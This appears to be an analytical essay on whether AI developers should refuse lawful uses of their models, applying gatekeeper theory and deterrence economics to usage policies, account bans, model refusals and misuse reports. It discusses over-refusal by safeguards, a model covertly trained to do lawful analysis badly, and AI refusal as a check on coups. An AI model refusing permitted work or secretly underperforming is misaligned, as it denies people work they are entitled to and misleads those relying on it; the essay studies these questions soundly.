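# Should AI Developers Refuse Lawful Uses of Their Models? Gatekeeper Theory and Its Record

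## What a gatekeeper is, and how an AI developer can refuse a use

AI developers sell access to their models on conditions, some of which rule out lawful uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to use its models for political campaigning or real-money gambling. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats. Legal scholars call a private party a gatekeeper if it can stop other people's misconduct by withholding a service they need. Banks, auditors and securities lawyers have long acted as gatekeepers, mostly in support of existing law. Whether AI developers should also act as gatekeepers against uses that no law forbids is a newer and less settled question.

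Microsoft made a refusal of this general kind in September 2025, when it switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for Israel's Ministry of Defense. On 6 August the Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 August that its standard terms of service prohibit such a use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the review, though unfinished, had found evidence of use in breach of those terms. Microsoft could act on that evidence without showing that anyone had broken a law. The news agency JNS, in *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, cited the Guardian's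 report that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first story, reportedly to Amazon.

### Kraakman's definition and conditions

The law professor Reinier Kraakman gave the standard definition in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He asked when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. He singled out private parties "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers", and called the liability the law places on them gatekeeper liability. The usual examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A firm can be a gatekeeper without this liability if it can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate.

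Kraakman did not think the law should press every such firm into service. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions he set for doing so:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to prevent it are "missing or inadequate".
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
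4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

He also counted the burdens on innocent third parties, such as the friction policing creates between a gatekeeper and everyone else it deals with.

The condition about penalties rests on a calculation that Huang (2023), in the law dissertation *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, takes from the economist Gary Becker. A would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, p × s, where p is the chance of detection and s is the size of the penalty. In practice a state can't save on policing just by making s enormous, because a fine beyond the offender's means adds nothing and prison is expensive to run. It also has to raise p, which costs money too, and private parties who see the wrongdoing early can often do this more cheaply than the police. Suppose the police catch half of all offenders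 and the sentence is one year, so the expected penalty is six months. If a private party independently detects half of all offenders as well, the chance of detection rises to 75% and the expected penalty to nine months. Huang's private party in this example is a potential victim, but the dissertation then applies the reasoning to gatekeepers. A gatekeeper that withholds its service can do more than raise the chance of detection, because it may prevent the offence.

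The arithmetic does not apply to a lawful use, because s is zero and better detection by the state changes nothing. Kraakman was writing about misconduct that penalties fail to deter, but the legislature has not tried penalizing a lawful use, either because it chose to allow the use or because it never considered it. A developer that refuses such a use can rely on Kraakman's first condition only if it first explains why the lack of a penalty is a mistake.

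The Microsoft case looks weakest on his condition of reliable prevention. If the unit did move its recordings to Amazon, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance may have continued much as before. Such substitution, in which a refused customer gets an equivalent service elsewhere, is a particular problem with AI because some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it outside the developer's control.

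Huang condenses the four conditions to three (efficacy, cost and incentive) and reverses the last. In Huang's version, a suitable gatekeeper must already have an incentive to prevent misconduct, since the state then spends less on disciplining it. Kraakman's condition for liability is instead that the private incentive is absent or too weak. Both conditions can hold when a firm has some incentive but not enough. Kraakman's version is the better guide to when the law should compel a firm to act, because a legal duty to do what the firm would do anyway achieves little beyond adding paperwork. Huang's version matters more for a developer deciding on its own whether to refuse, because without a legal duty, only the developer's own incentives will sustain the refusal once it becomes expensive.

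### Reputational capital

The incentive scholars mention most often is reputational capital, the trust a firm builds by dealing with many clients over many years. Langenbucher (2026) gives the usual argument in *AI Gatekeepers*, which is mainly about firms that audit and certify AI systems. An auditor that helps one client deceive investors earns that client's fees once, but it risks the trust on which all its other business depends, which is normally worth far more. Let f be what the firm gains by going along with the client, q the chance that outsiders find out, and R the value of the business it would then lose. Refusing pays whenever q × R is greater than f.

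Huang explains that after an auditor misses a fraud, investors trust the accounts of its other clients less and demand a higher return for holding their shares. Companies looking for an auditor then go elsewhere. An auditor with a good record helps its clients raise money more cheaply and can charge them more for its work.

Langenbucher also collects the objections, each concerning one of the three quantities. Outsiders often cannot tell that a gatekeeper has failed, so q may be close to zero. A single client may pay so much that f outweighs the rest, especially when the firm also sells it consulting. R shrinks when a firm nears the end of its life and has little future business to protect, and it may also shrink in a market boom, when investors may put little value on a careful auditor.

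A large AI developer has many customers, so no single one should tempt it much. Having many customers should also make R large, but they have less reason than an auditor's clients to care about the developer's reputation. A company hires an auditor partly for its good name, because a signature from a firm that will sign anything is worth little. The customer of an AI model wants working code or a good translation, and gets the same result whether or not the developer also serves dishonest customers. A developer's reputational loss therefore has to come through customers who leave in protest, employees who resign or governments that take an interest, and these groups may disagree about what they want. Hardly anyone thinks less of an auditor for refusing to sign false accounts, but a developer that refuses a *lawful* use may lose as much goodwill as it would have by agreeing. Reputation gives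 a developer a reason to care what people think of its refusals, but that does not ensure that it refuses the right things.

### Enforcing the law and adding to it

The larger difference from the classic cases is that a developer refusing a lawful use writes the rule it applies. Langenbucher describes gatekeepers as helping companies comply with the law, which auditors, securities lawyers and banks all do. An auditor who refuses to sign false accounts is applying rules that someone else wrote, and a court can later decide whether the auditor applied them correctly.

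Anthropic's policy does both things, sometimes under a single heading. Its section on weapons forbids customers to "illegally acquire, sell, or transfer weapons", which repeats the law. It also forbids them to develop, produce, design or test weapons, without the qualifier "illegally". A licensed arms manufacturer can design a missile legally but would breach the policy if it used Claude, Anthropic's model, to do so. Anthropic says that it excludes only prohibited uses, not whole industries, but this distinction makes little practical difference to a company whose whole business is designing missiles.

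Kraakman's definition assumes that everybody knows what the misconduct is. When a use is lawful, the developer has to decide for itself what counts as misconduct, with no court to correct it if it is wrong. The developer may also have its own interests at stake. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a study of 30 developers' rules, found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable, that they seldom disclose how they enforce their decisions, and that some use the rules to keep competitors away from their models. OpenAI, for example, bars customers from using its models to help train rival ones. Its stated reason is that training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That may well be true, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive counts.

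Private rules stricter than the law are not new. Klyman notes that some public libraries forbid people to print sex toys or swastikas on their 3D printers. An older example is Prodigy, an online service of the 1990s that advertised itself as suitable for families and removed messages it found objectionable. As Zittrain recounts, a New York court held in 1995 that by screening messages Prodigy had taken on a publisher's responsibility for them, including one that allegedly defamed an investment bank. Four years earlier, another court had found a competitor, CompuServe, not liable because it mistakenly believed that CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded. Prodigy's voluntary gatekeeping left it worse off until Congress overrode the ruling in 1996.

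### The instruments of refusal

A developer can refuse a use in at least five ways, listed below from weakest to strongest. They differ in how much the customer can still do without the developer's agreement.

The weakest way to refuse a use is the usage policy, the published list of what customers may not do. Developers make it binding by writing it into their terms of service or into the licence that comes with a model. OpenAI's current policy, for example, bans "real money gambling" with no exception for licensed casinos. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies, as they stood in April 2024, and found wide disagreement. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation or disinformation, but only nine restricted political content and only seven mentioned weapons or surveillance. Many uses involving politics, weapons or surveillance are lawful in many places, so a customer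 refused by one developer could often turn to another whose policy did not mention that use. A policy works only if customers obey it or the developer notices that they have not.

A contract term binds one named customer, and can be looser or tighter than the general policy. Anthropic says it may tailor contract restrictions to the mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over terms of this kind. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, for an approved partner and an approved use, and may require written terms. A developer can also end a contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced on 28 August 2026 that the company would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, because it could not be confident that the new owner would keep to its terms.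 OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, choosing to give the longest notice the contract provided for. It was acting on a prediction about SpaceX, based on earlier dealings with Elon Musk's companies.

Model refusal works on each request as it arrives. Klyman separates rules about what users may do from rules about what the model itself will do, and describes two ways to impose rules on the model. Developers can train it on human feedback so that it tends to decline certain requests, or they can filter its output with a separate program called a classifier. Anthropic's policy provides for "real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs" and adds that a block does not in itself mean the user has broken a rule. The policy thus acknowledges that the safeguards also stop permitted work, a problem known as over-refusal.

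Anthropic has recently used model refusal to enforce a rule that clearly goes beyond the law. Its policy now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the rule covers extreme and deliberate abuse, and that Anthropic enforces it mainly by having Claude end the conversation. A month before the rule took effect on 12 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash against it.

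With tiered access, the developer withholds a capability from the public and releases it to customers it has checked. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI forbids any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without its review and approval. Tiered access is stronger than model refusal because users can reword a request the model has refused and try again, but users outside the approved group have to persuade the developer first. It also lets honest specialists avoid the blocks that everyone else meets.

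Closing an account cuts off all of a customer's uses, including permitted ones. Anthropic says it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" even if it only suspects a violation, and it forbids people it has banned from returning under another account. OpenAI says it may withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", and it lets customers appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of accounts banned in the second half of 2025 at 1.45 million. This total is a poor measure of how often Anthropic refuses lawful uses, because Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its other terms and its rules on which countries it serves.

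Kraakman named the roles a gatekeeper can take, and two of them fit these instruments quite well. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a developer does when it closes an account. A chaperone watches a client closely over time and steers its conduct. A model that reads every request is in some ways a chaperone, though it usually lacks the knowledge of the client's business that an accountant gains over the years. Neither role helps much once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer then has only its licence and whatever refusals it trained into the model beforehand. In Klyman's study, 12 of the 30 developers had released their main models with open weights.

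## Deciding whether the law leaves a gap that refusal should fill

A developer that can refuse a use still needs a reason to do so. Where the threat of punishment already keeps people from misusing a model, refusal adds little besides inconvenience. Refusal is more useful where the law deters misuse poorly or not at all, though filling that gap may still not be a private company's role.

### Where the threat of punishment fails

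Becker's expected penalty deters an offender only when it exceeds the gain from the offence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and use it to work out the right fine. If an act does harm h and the state catches a share p of the people who commit it, the fine should be h/p. Suppose a factory does $1 million of damage to a river, and inspectors catch one such factory in five. The fine should be $5 million. The expected fine then equals the $1 million of damage, and the factory will pollute only if it gains more than that.

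This works only if the factory has $5 million, since a fine beyond its means adds no deterrence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that people with few assets engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do. Polinsky and Shavell recommend that the state use fines first and add prison once the offender's money runs out. But prison does not deter people the police cannot reach, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that many people who do harm with AI are abroad or anonymous.

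The same limit applies sooner to acts that are hard to detect. If inspectors catch only one polluter in a hundred, the right fine for $1 million of damage is $100 million, which few polluters could pay. A huge but unlikely fine may not deter even those who could pay it. Curl and Rozenshtein cite criminological research finding that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, suggests putting a fence round a reservoir when the people who pollute it are hard to catch.

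A large enough penalty can deter an irreversible act as well as any other, but each failure to deter one is more serious because a court cannot undo the harm afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of election interference, since rerunning the vote would not erase its effect on voters. They add that some harms happen too fast for the courts to prevent. A fake video released two days before an election will have influenced voters before a judge has read the complaint.

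### When prevention is better than punishment

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, sets out four considerations for choosing between making people pay after they do harm and regulating them beforehand:

1. whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
2. whether the people who cause harm could pay for it in full;
3. whether they might escape being sued;
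4. what each method costs to administer.

He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, the regulator knows too little about the risk for regulation to be enough, and liability is also inadequate because some offenders escape suit or cannot pay.

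His later chapter, which includes the reservoir example, explains how knowledge and cost affect whether the state should prevent a harm or penalize it afterward. If the state does not know how likely anyone is to step on a live wire, it does better to wait and penalize the harm, since the harm is evidence of the danger. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers do not, it does better to ban the insecticide, because a penalty cannot deter people from a risk they are unaware of. Fencing a reservoir costs less than policing it day and night, but putting a police officer in every car would cost far too much, even though it would prevent a great deal of bad driving.

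Refusal by developers does fairly well on three of these four considerations. Some of the people a developer might refuse have little money, and some would be hard to find and sue. Refusal also costs little to administer compared with putting an officer in every car, because the model processes each request anyway. The fourth consideration, knowledge, is more difficult because only the customer knows what the answer is for, although the developer knows more about what its model can do, much as the state knows more than the farmer about the insecticide. Refusal is therefore most useful when the capability itself is dangerous, such as help with making a virus more infectious, and least useful when the harm depends on what someone does with an ordinary answer. Curl and Rozenshtein note, for example, that the same ability produces phishing emails and honest marketing copy.

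Shavell also shows why it can help to act before any harm occurs. Suppose an act benefits the offender by 50 and has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if the harm happens must be at least 500 to deter the act, so it works only on people who have 500 to lose. A penalty that applies every time someone commits the act need only be 50. A developer that closes an account for breaching its usage policy imposes the second kind of penalty, because it need not wait for anyone to get hurt. But the customer loses only the account, which may be worth much less than 50 if a rival's model does the same job.

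Like Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper, though, Shavell's analysis takes it as settled what counts as harm.

### How much a gate has to block

Suppose an offence would bring the offender $1 million, and the offender has $2 million that a court could take. The chance of punishment is 0.2, so the expected penalty is $400,000. Attempting the offence costs $50,000. Without a gatekeeper, the offence is worth $550,000 to the offender, who goes ahead. Punishment alone would prevent this only if a court imposed a penalty of $4.75 million, which the offender does not have, or the police raised the chance of punishment to 0.475.

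Now add a gate that blocks a share q of attempts, and assume that nobody punishes a blocked attempt. In millions of dollars, an attempt is worth

(1 − q)(1 − 0.4) − 0.05.

The expected value of an attempt falls below zero only when q, the share of attempts blocked, is greater than about 92%. If a gate blocks half of all attempts, each one is worth $250,000 on average, so a sensible offender would still try.

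A lawful act carries no penalty, so an attempt is worth (1 − q) − 0.05, and the gate must block more than 95% of attempts to deter them. The table compares the two cases.

| Share of attempts blocked | Value of an attempt if the act is unlawful | Value of an attempt if the act is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $550,000 | $950,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 93% | −$8,000 | $20,000 |
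| 97% | −$32,000 | −$20,000 |

The two thresholds are surprisingly close because, when the law is this weak, prevention depends mostly on the gatekeeper, whether or not the act is lawful.

A gate that falls below the threshold can still be worth having. If 100 offenders each try once and give up when refused, a gate that blocks 90% of attempts lets ten succeed instead of 100. But an offender who can keep trying will need ten attempts on average, at a total cost of $500,000. For an unlawful act, that still leaves an expected profit of $100,000, so all 100 eventually get through. If an attempt costs $50 instead of $50,000, as it might when trying again means rewording a request, the gate has to block more than 99.99% of attempts before it deters anyone.

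Reporting blocked attempts makes deterrence much easier. If the developer told the police about every blocked attempt, and courts punished a fifth of these as heavily as the completed offence, the offender would face the expected penalty of $400,000 whether or not the gate blocked the attempt. The gate would then deter once it blocked more than 55% of attempts. More generally, Huang notes that a heavier penalty makes reporting a stronger deterrent but not blocking alone, since an offender who is only blocked never faces the penalty. Reporting doesn't help deter lawful uses, because the police would have no offence to investigate.

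The example also leaves out substitution, which is easier when the use is lawful, because the customer can look for another supplier quite openly.

### Four kinds of lawful use

The zero in that calculation can have different causes, and the case for refusal depends on which one applies. Suppose a customer buys the location records of a million phones from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The customer asks a model to work out where each owner lives and worships and which protests they attend. Assume no law where the customer operates forbids the purchase or the analysis.

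Lawmakers may have *deliberately permitted* agencies to analyse purchased records without a warrant. Perhaps they debated a bill requiring one, heard from the police and privacy groups, and voted it down. A developer that then refuses the analysis is overruling a decision that voters elected other people to make, so it cannot say that it is filling a gap. It may still decline the work as a matter of taste or conscience, as OpenAI does with licensed casinos.

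It is hard to tell whether lawmakers meant to permit a use. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Most bills fail, often because nobody got round to them, so a bill's death in committee is weak evidence of what the legislature wanted. Sometimes lawmakers want a ban but the constitution prevents it. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes because the laws might suppress parody and satire. The courts relied on the First Amendment, which restrains governments but not private companies, so a developer could refuse to make the same videos without violating it. The developer would still have to address the courts' concern, because a refusal can stifle satire as much as a statute can.

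Lawmakers may instead have *never considered* the use. They may have allowed the sale of location records when few people could do much with them. If an analyst needs an hour to study one person's movements, studying a million people would take that analyst about 500 years of full-time work. The amount of work protected people without a law, and a model that can do it in a week removes that protection.

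A good argument for refusal here is that it keeps things roughly as they were until lawmakers decide, which implies that the refusal should end when they do. But most new uses are harmless, and plenty are valuable. A city could use the same records to plan its bus routes. A developer therefore needs some evidence that lawmakers would object, and the best evidence is probably a law against achieving the same result by older means. If the police need a warrant to follow one suspect's phone, lawmakers would probably not have wanted them to follow a million phones without one, though that is still a guess. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive rules require someone to predict harms and tend to be too broad, particularly for a technology with so many applications.

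The use may appear lawful but have a *hidden unlawful purpose*. A customer may say it is studying shopping habits when it really wants to find women who have left violent husbands. The law forbids what the customer plans to do, so the penalty is not zero. A developer that refuses is supporting existing law, as a bank does when it turns away a money launderer, and nobody can fairly accuse it of making up rules.

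But honest customers send the same request. In Shavell's example, a state that cannot tell who will threaten someone with a gun may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying one. Polinsky and Shavell show that punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by offending. A developer that closes the accounts of honest researchers along with those of stalkers gives the researchers less reason to be open about their work.

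Finally, the use may be lawful because the *user controls the law*. A governing party could exempt its security service from the privacy statute and then use the location records to identify everyone who attended the opposition's rallies. It could also leave the penalty in place and tell prosecutors not to pursue the service. Better-designed fines will not deter a government that sets them, decides whether to enforce them, and collects the money.

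The potential harm is greatest here, and the argument for refusal is strong in principle. It is hard to apply in practice, because every elected government controls the law to some extent, and a legislature that loosens privacy rules may only be doing its job. A developer needs a narrower test than "the government changed the law to suit itself". It could ask whether the use would damage the means by which people could change the law back, chiefly elections, courts and a free press. Under that test, a developer would refuse to help track people who attend opposition rallies but would help track lorries to plan a motorway, even if the same legislature had authorized both.

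People will disagree about which description fits. An agency that analyses purchased records is likely to say that lawmakers permitted the practice. A privacy group may answer that lawmakers never imagined it, and an opposition politician may say that the government arranged it. A developer has to choose between these accounts without any special expertise in doing so.

### The democratic objection

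The most serious argument against refusing lawful uses concerns who gets to choose. A legislature that leaves an act lawful has often made a decision, even if no statute records it. Laws are compromises between people who disagree, and what a law leaves alone is part of the compromise. The losing side has to persuade voters to change the law, but if it can persuade an AI company's management to refuse the use instead, it gets much of what it wanted without winning an election.

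Customers can complain to a company about its usage policy, but they have less recourse than they do against a statute, which they can challenge in court or oppose by voting against the people who passed it. This matters more when a few companies supply a technology that most businesses and agencies depend on, because their shared refusals can restrict people almost as effectively as a statute. Control of a company can also pass to people with different views. Someone who is pleased when a developer refuses to help with surveillance may object if its next owners refuse to help trade unions or abortion clinics, both of which may be lawful.

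The objection is stronger when the customer is an elected government. In early 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government in a related appeal. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that decisions about fighting wars belong to constitutionally accountable officials, and that a company cannot market itself as essential to national defence and then decide when the country may use its technology. An essay in Lawfare questioned Anthropic's use of "constitution" for the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.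 Constitutions normally limit rulers to protect the people they rule, so the essay questioned where a company gets the authority to issue one.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's response to the district court, Thayer (2026) concedes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer's objection is therefore to *partial* refusal. Thayer argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical service creates a risk for the people relying on it, even if it means no harm. This is meant to explain why a company that may refuse to sell anything is not also free to sell some things and not others.

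That is a good argument against surprises, such as a service that stops in the middle of an operation. It is much weaker against a limit the supplier states before anyone signs, because a customer who dislikes the limit can buy elsewhere or do without.

### Four replies

The simplest reply is that companies are free to choose their customers. A developer that declines to analyse location records is not making law. It fines and imprisons nobody, and the customer keeps every legal right it had before. Customers are also free to choose their suppliers. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the court's August 2026 ruling left the Pentagon free to end its relationship with Anthropic by lawful means and switch suppliers.

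This reply works well for an ordinary company in a competitive market. It gets weaker as alternatives disappear, because a refusal that the customer cannot get around starts to look like a prohibition. Freedom to refuse also covers foolish refusals as well as wise ones, so even if the reply shows that a developer *may* refuse a use, it gives no reason to think that the developer *should*.

A second reply is that legislation is slow. Colorado enacted a law on discrimination by automated decision systems in May 2024. In March 2026, when Curl and Rozenshtein published their guide, the law was still not due to take effect until June at the earliest. AI models change a lot in two years, and a developer that waits for the law may spend those years helping with something lawmakers are about to ban.

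American states passed almost 150 new laws in a year, so lawmaking does not seem to be paralyzed. Nearly every state has banned sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent to them, which suggests that legislatures can act when most people agree. Where they are slow, it is often because people disagree, and a company that steps in is then taking a side. Slow lawmaking is also a reason to refuse only those uses that lawmakers have not yet considered. Once they have voted to allow a use, the developer can no longer cite delay. A refusal based on delay should therefore have a review date, so that it does not remain in place after the reason for it is gone.

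The third reply is known as the "many hands" argument. Large abuses of power have usually needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, clerks and technicians, and some of them could refuse. If a secret programme to track dissidents needs 100 analysts, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. Replacing the analysts with a model that does whatever its operator asks removes this protection. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, lists an AI workforce "singularly loyal to institutional leaders" among its risk factors. On this view, a developer that refuses to let its model do such work restores a check that automation removed.

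Of the four replies, this one is the most relevant to governments that control the law, because it doesn't depend on the law. But a developer's refusal is a weaker check than the analysts' ability to refuse. The analysts made 100 separate decisions, and the programme needed nearly all of them to cooperate. A customer buying AI needs only one willing supplier. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the customer still has about a two in three chance of finding one that agrees. Having fewer suppliers would make refusal more effective, but it would also leave the decision in fewer hands, which is the danger the argument is about. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. It also lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, alongside heads of state and military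 officials, which makes it uncomfortable to prevent coups by giving those leaders a veto over everybody else.

The "many hands" argument has another problem, whether it is applied to human officials or to AI. Officials who can withhold cooperation from a tyrant can also withhold it from an elected government whose reforms they dislike. The argument therefore supports refusing flagrant abuses, which people of very different politics would recognize, better than it supports refusing policies that merely divide opinion.

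The last reply draws on experience with an earlier technology. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes how companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook restrain government surveillance, which depends on their cooperation. In 2016, for example, Apple challenged a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino terrorists. In his account, companies resist by insisting on correct procedure and going to court, by designing products that make surveillance harder, and by rallying legislators and the public. He argues that this resistance can strengthen democratic control, because it brings Congress, the courts and other agencies into decisions that the security services might otherwise make alone.

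So unelected companies can sometimes make a government more accountable. But Rozenshtein also thinks companies undermine democratic control of surveillance when they change their technology in a way that stops the government from using its lawful powers. By that standard, a developer has a fairly strong case if it publishes its objection to the bulk analysis of location records, puts it in the contract and argues for it before a legislature. Its case is much weaker if it quietly trains its model to do the analysis badly, because nobody outside the company knows there is a decision to dispute.

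Unlike a developer refusing a lawful use, Apple had a court order to challenge, and a judge could have ruled on whether the law required its help. The developer has no such question for a judge to decide, since everyone agrees that the law permits the use. Its objection can lead to a public decision only if legislators take up the matter. If they vote to allow the analysis after a fair debate, the developer's only remaining ground for refusing is its freedom to choose its customers, and it may lose some of them.

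## Checking whether the developer can detect the use and whether refusal stops it

A developer cannot refuse a use it never notices, and refusal does not prevent the use if the customer gets the same help elsewhere. Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention covers both problems. AI developers see more of their customers' work than most suppliers do, but often not the part they would need to see to decide whether to refuse it.

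### What the developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every prompt, uploaded file and answer, along with the account's payment details and hours of activity, and can compare accounts with one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of accounts that drafted English emails to American officials, supposedly from a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, mostly worked mainland office hours, and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The combination made the Hong Kong story doubtful, although many honest people do each of these things. Users in a romance-scam network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia were less careful. Some told ChatGPT what they did for a living, and at least one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax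 advice.

A user's purpose is usually harder to detect, since much of the work behind a harmful project is routine. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that posed as ordinary Americans on social media. Besides writing posts, the group had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format worksheets, tasks that would not justify refusing anyone.

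Developers see even less of what happens after the model answers. In October 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use its models to make campaign material. Similarly, a customer who wants to trace a million phone owners may ask only for a program that matches coordinates to addresses. A bus company could need the same program, and either customer would run it on its own computers.

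Sometimes a developer cannot see how its model is used at all. Klyman lists one company, Aleph Alpha, that supplied its model weights to customers to run on their own premises. Other developers sell through cloud companies, under contracts that may change the usual restrictions. On a classified government network, the developer's cleared staff see at most what the agency allows. Developers therefore tend to know the most about individual chatbot users and the least about government agencies, whose lawful uses can be the hardest to judge.

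The developer can partly make up for this by asking what the model is for before it sells anything, though it may be unable to check the answer later. A customer with a lawful purpose has little reason to hide it, at least until developers start refusing, and a large customer normally negotiates a contract, which gives the developer a chance to ask.

### What the misuse reports show

Anthropic closed 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the second half of 2025. More users, more abuse, better detection or stricter enforcement of its rules on countries could each explain the rise, and the totals do not show which did. Over the same year, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% (1,000 of 35,000) to about 11% (42,000 of 398,000). Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct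 them.

OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or roughly two a month. Some of its cases started with outside evidence. The one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and the one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) came from an investigation into AI-generated social media posts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise describes combining automatic detection with user reports.

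Developers get less outside help of this kind when the use is lawful. WhatsApp has good reason to report scammers, and scam victims go to the police, but people whose movements an agency lawfully analyses may never find out. The remaining outside sources are journalists and whistleblowers. A newspaper story, for example, prompted Microsoft's investigation into the Israeli unit.

The longer reports describe selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic says these cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified and "aren't typical misuse". In one case, criminals stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, while the account details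 pointed to an innocent customer.

Only one of Anthropic's cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and that was a case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. This would be expected if the extra safeguards on those models worked, but also if the people misusing them were better at hiding. The reports don't show which explanation is right, because a developer can count only the misuse it finds. In the earlier example, a gate had to block more than 95% of attempts in order to deter a lawful act, but these reports don't show whether a real gate blocks 95% or 15%.

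Developers could roughly estimate how many harmful operations they miss with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer's own monitoring finds 60 harmful operations in a year, and tips from outsiders lead to 40, of which the monitoring had already found 12. The monitoring therefore caught 30% of the operations that outsiders knew about. If it caught 30% of all operations, there were about 200 in total, and about 112 escaped both methods. The true number would probably be higher, since operations that are hard for the developer to detect tend to be hard for others to detect too. Even so, outsiders would learn more if developers published these three numbers than they do from the total of closed accounts.

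It is also uncertain how much harm the detected operations did. OpenAI's main evidence about the Cambodian romance scam was what the scammers typed. It suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

### What a usage policy is worth in court

A developer that catches a customer breaking its policy can close the account without going to court. It needs a court if it wants compensation, or if the customer already has the finished work it wanted or has downloaded the model.

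Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would do much to help a developer enforce its terms of use. A software licence permits what the owner could otherwise forbid, usually under copyright. They argue that copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its output, in which case there may be nothing to license. A developer could rely on contract law instead, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so if a customer posts the model's output online, strangers can use it without having accepted any terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy.

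As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek money or a court order. They saw perfect test cases in open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Almost all of these models' licences banned making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users made them anyway. San Francisco's City Attorney, not a developer, sued the operators of websites that misused such models. A public lawyer can do this only when someone has broken a law, so the developer has to enforce its policy alone when a use is lawful.

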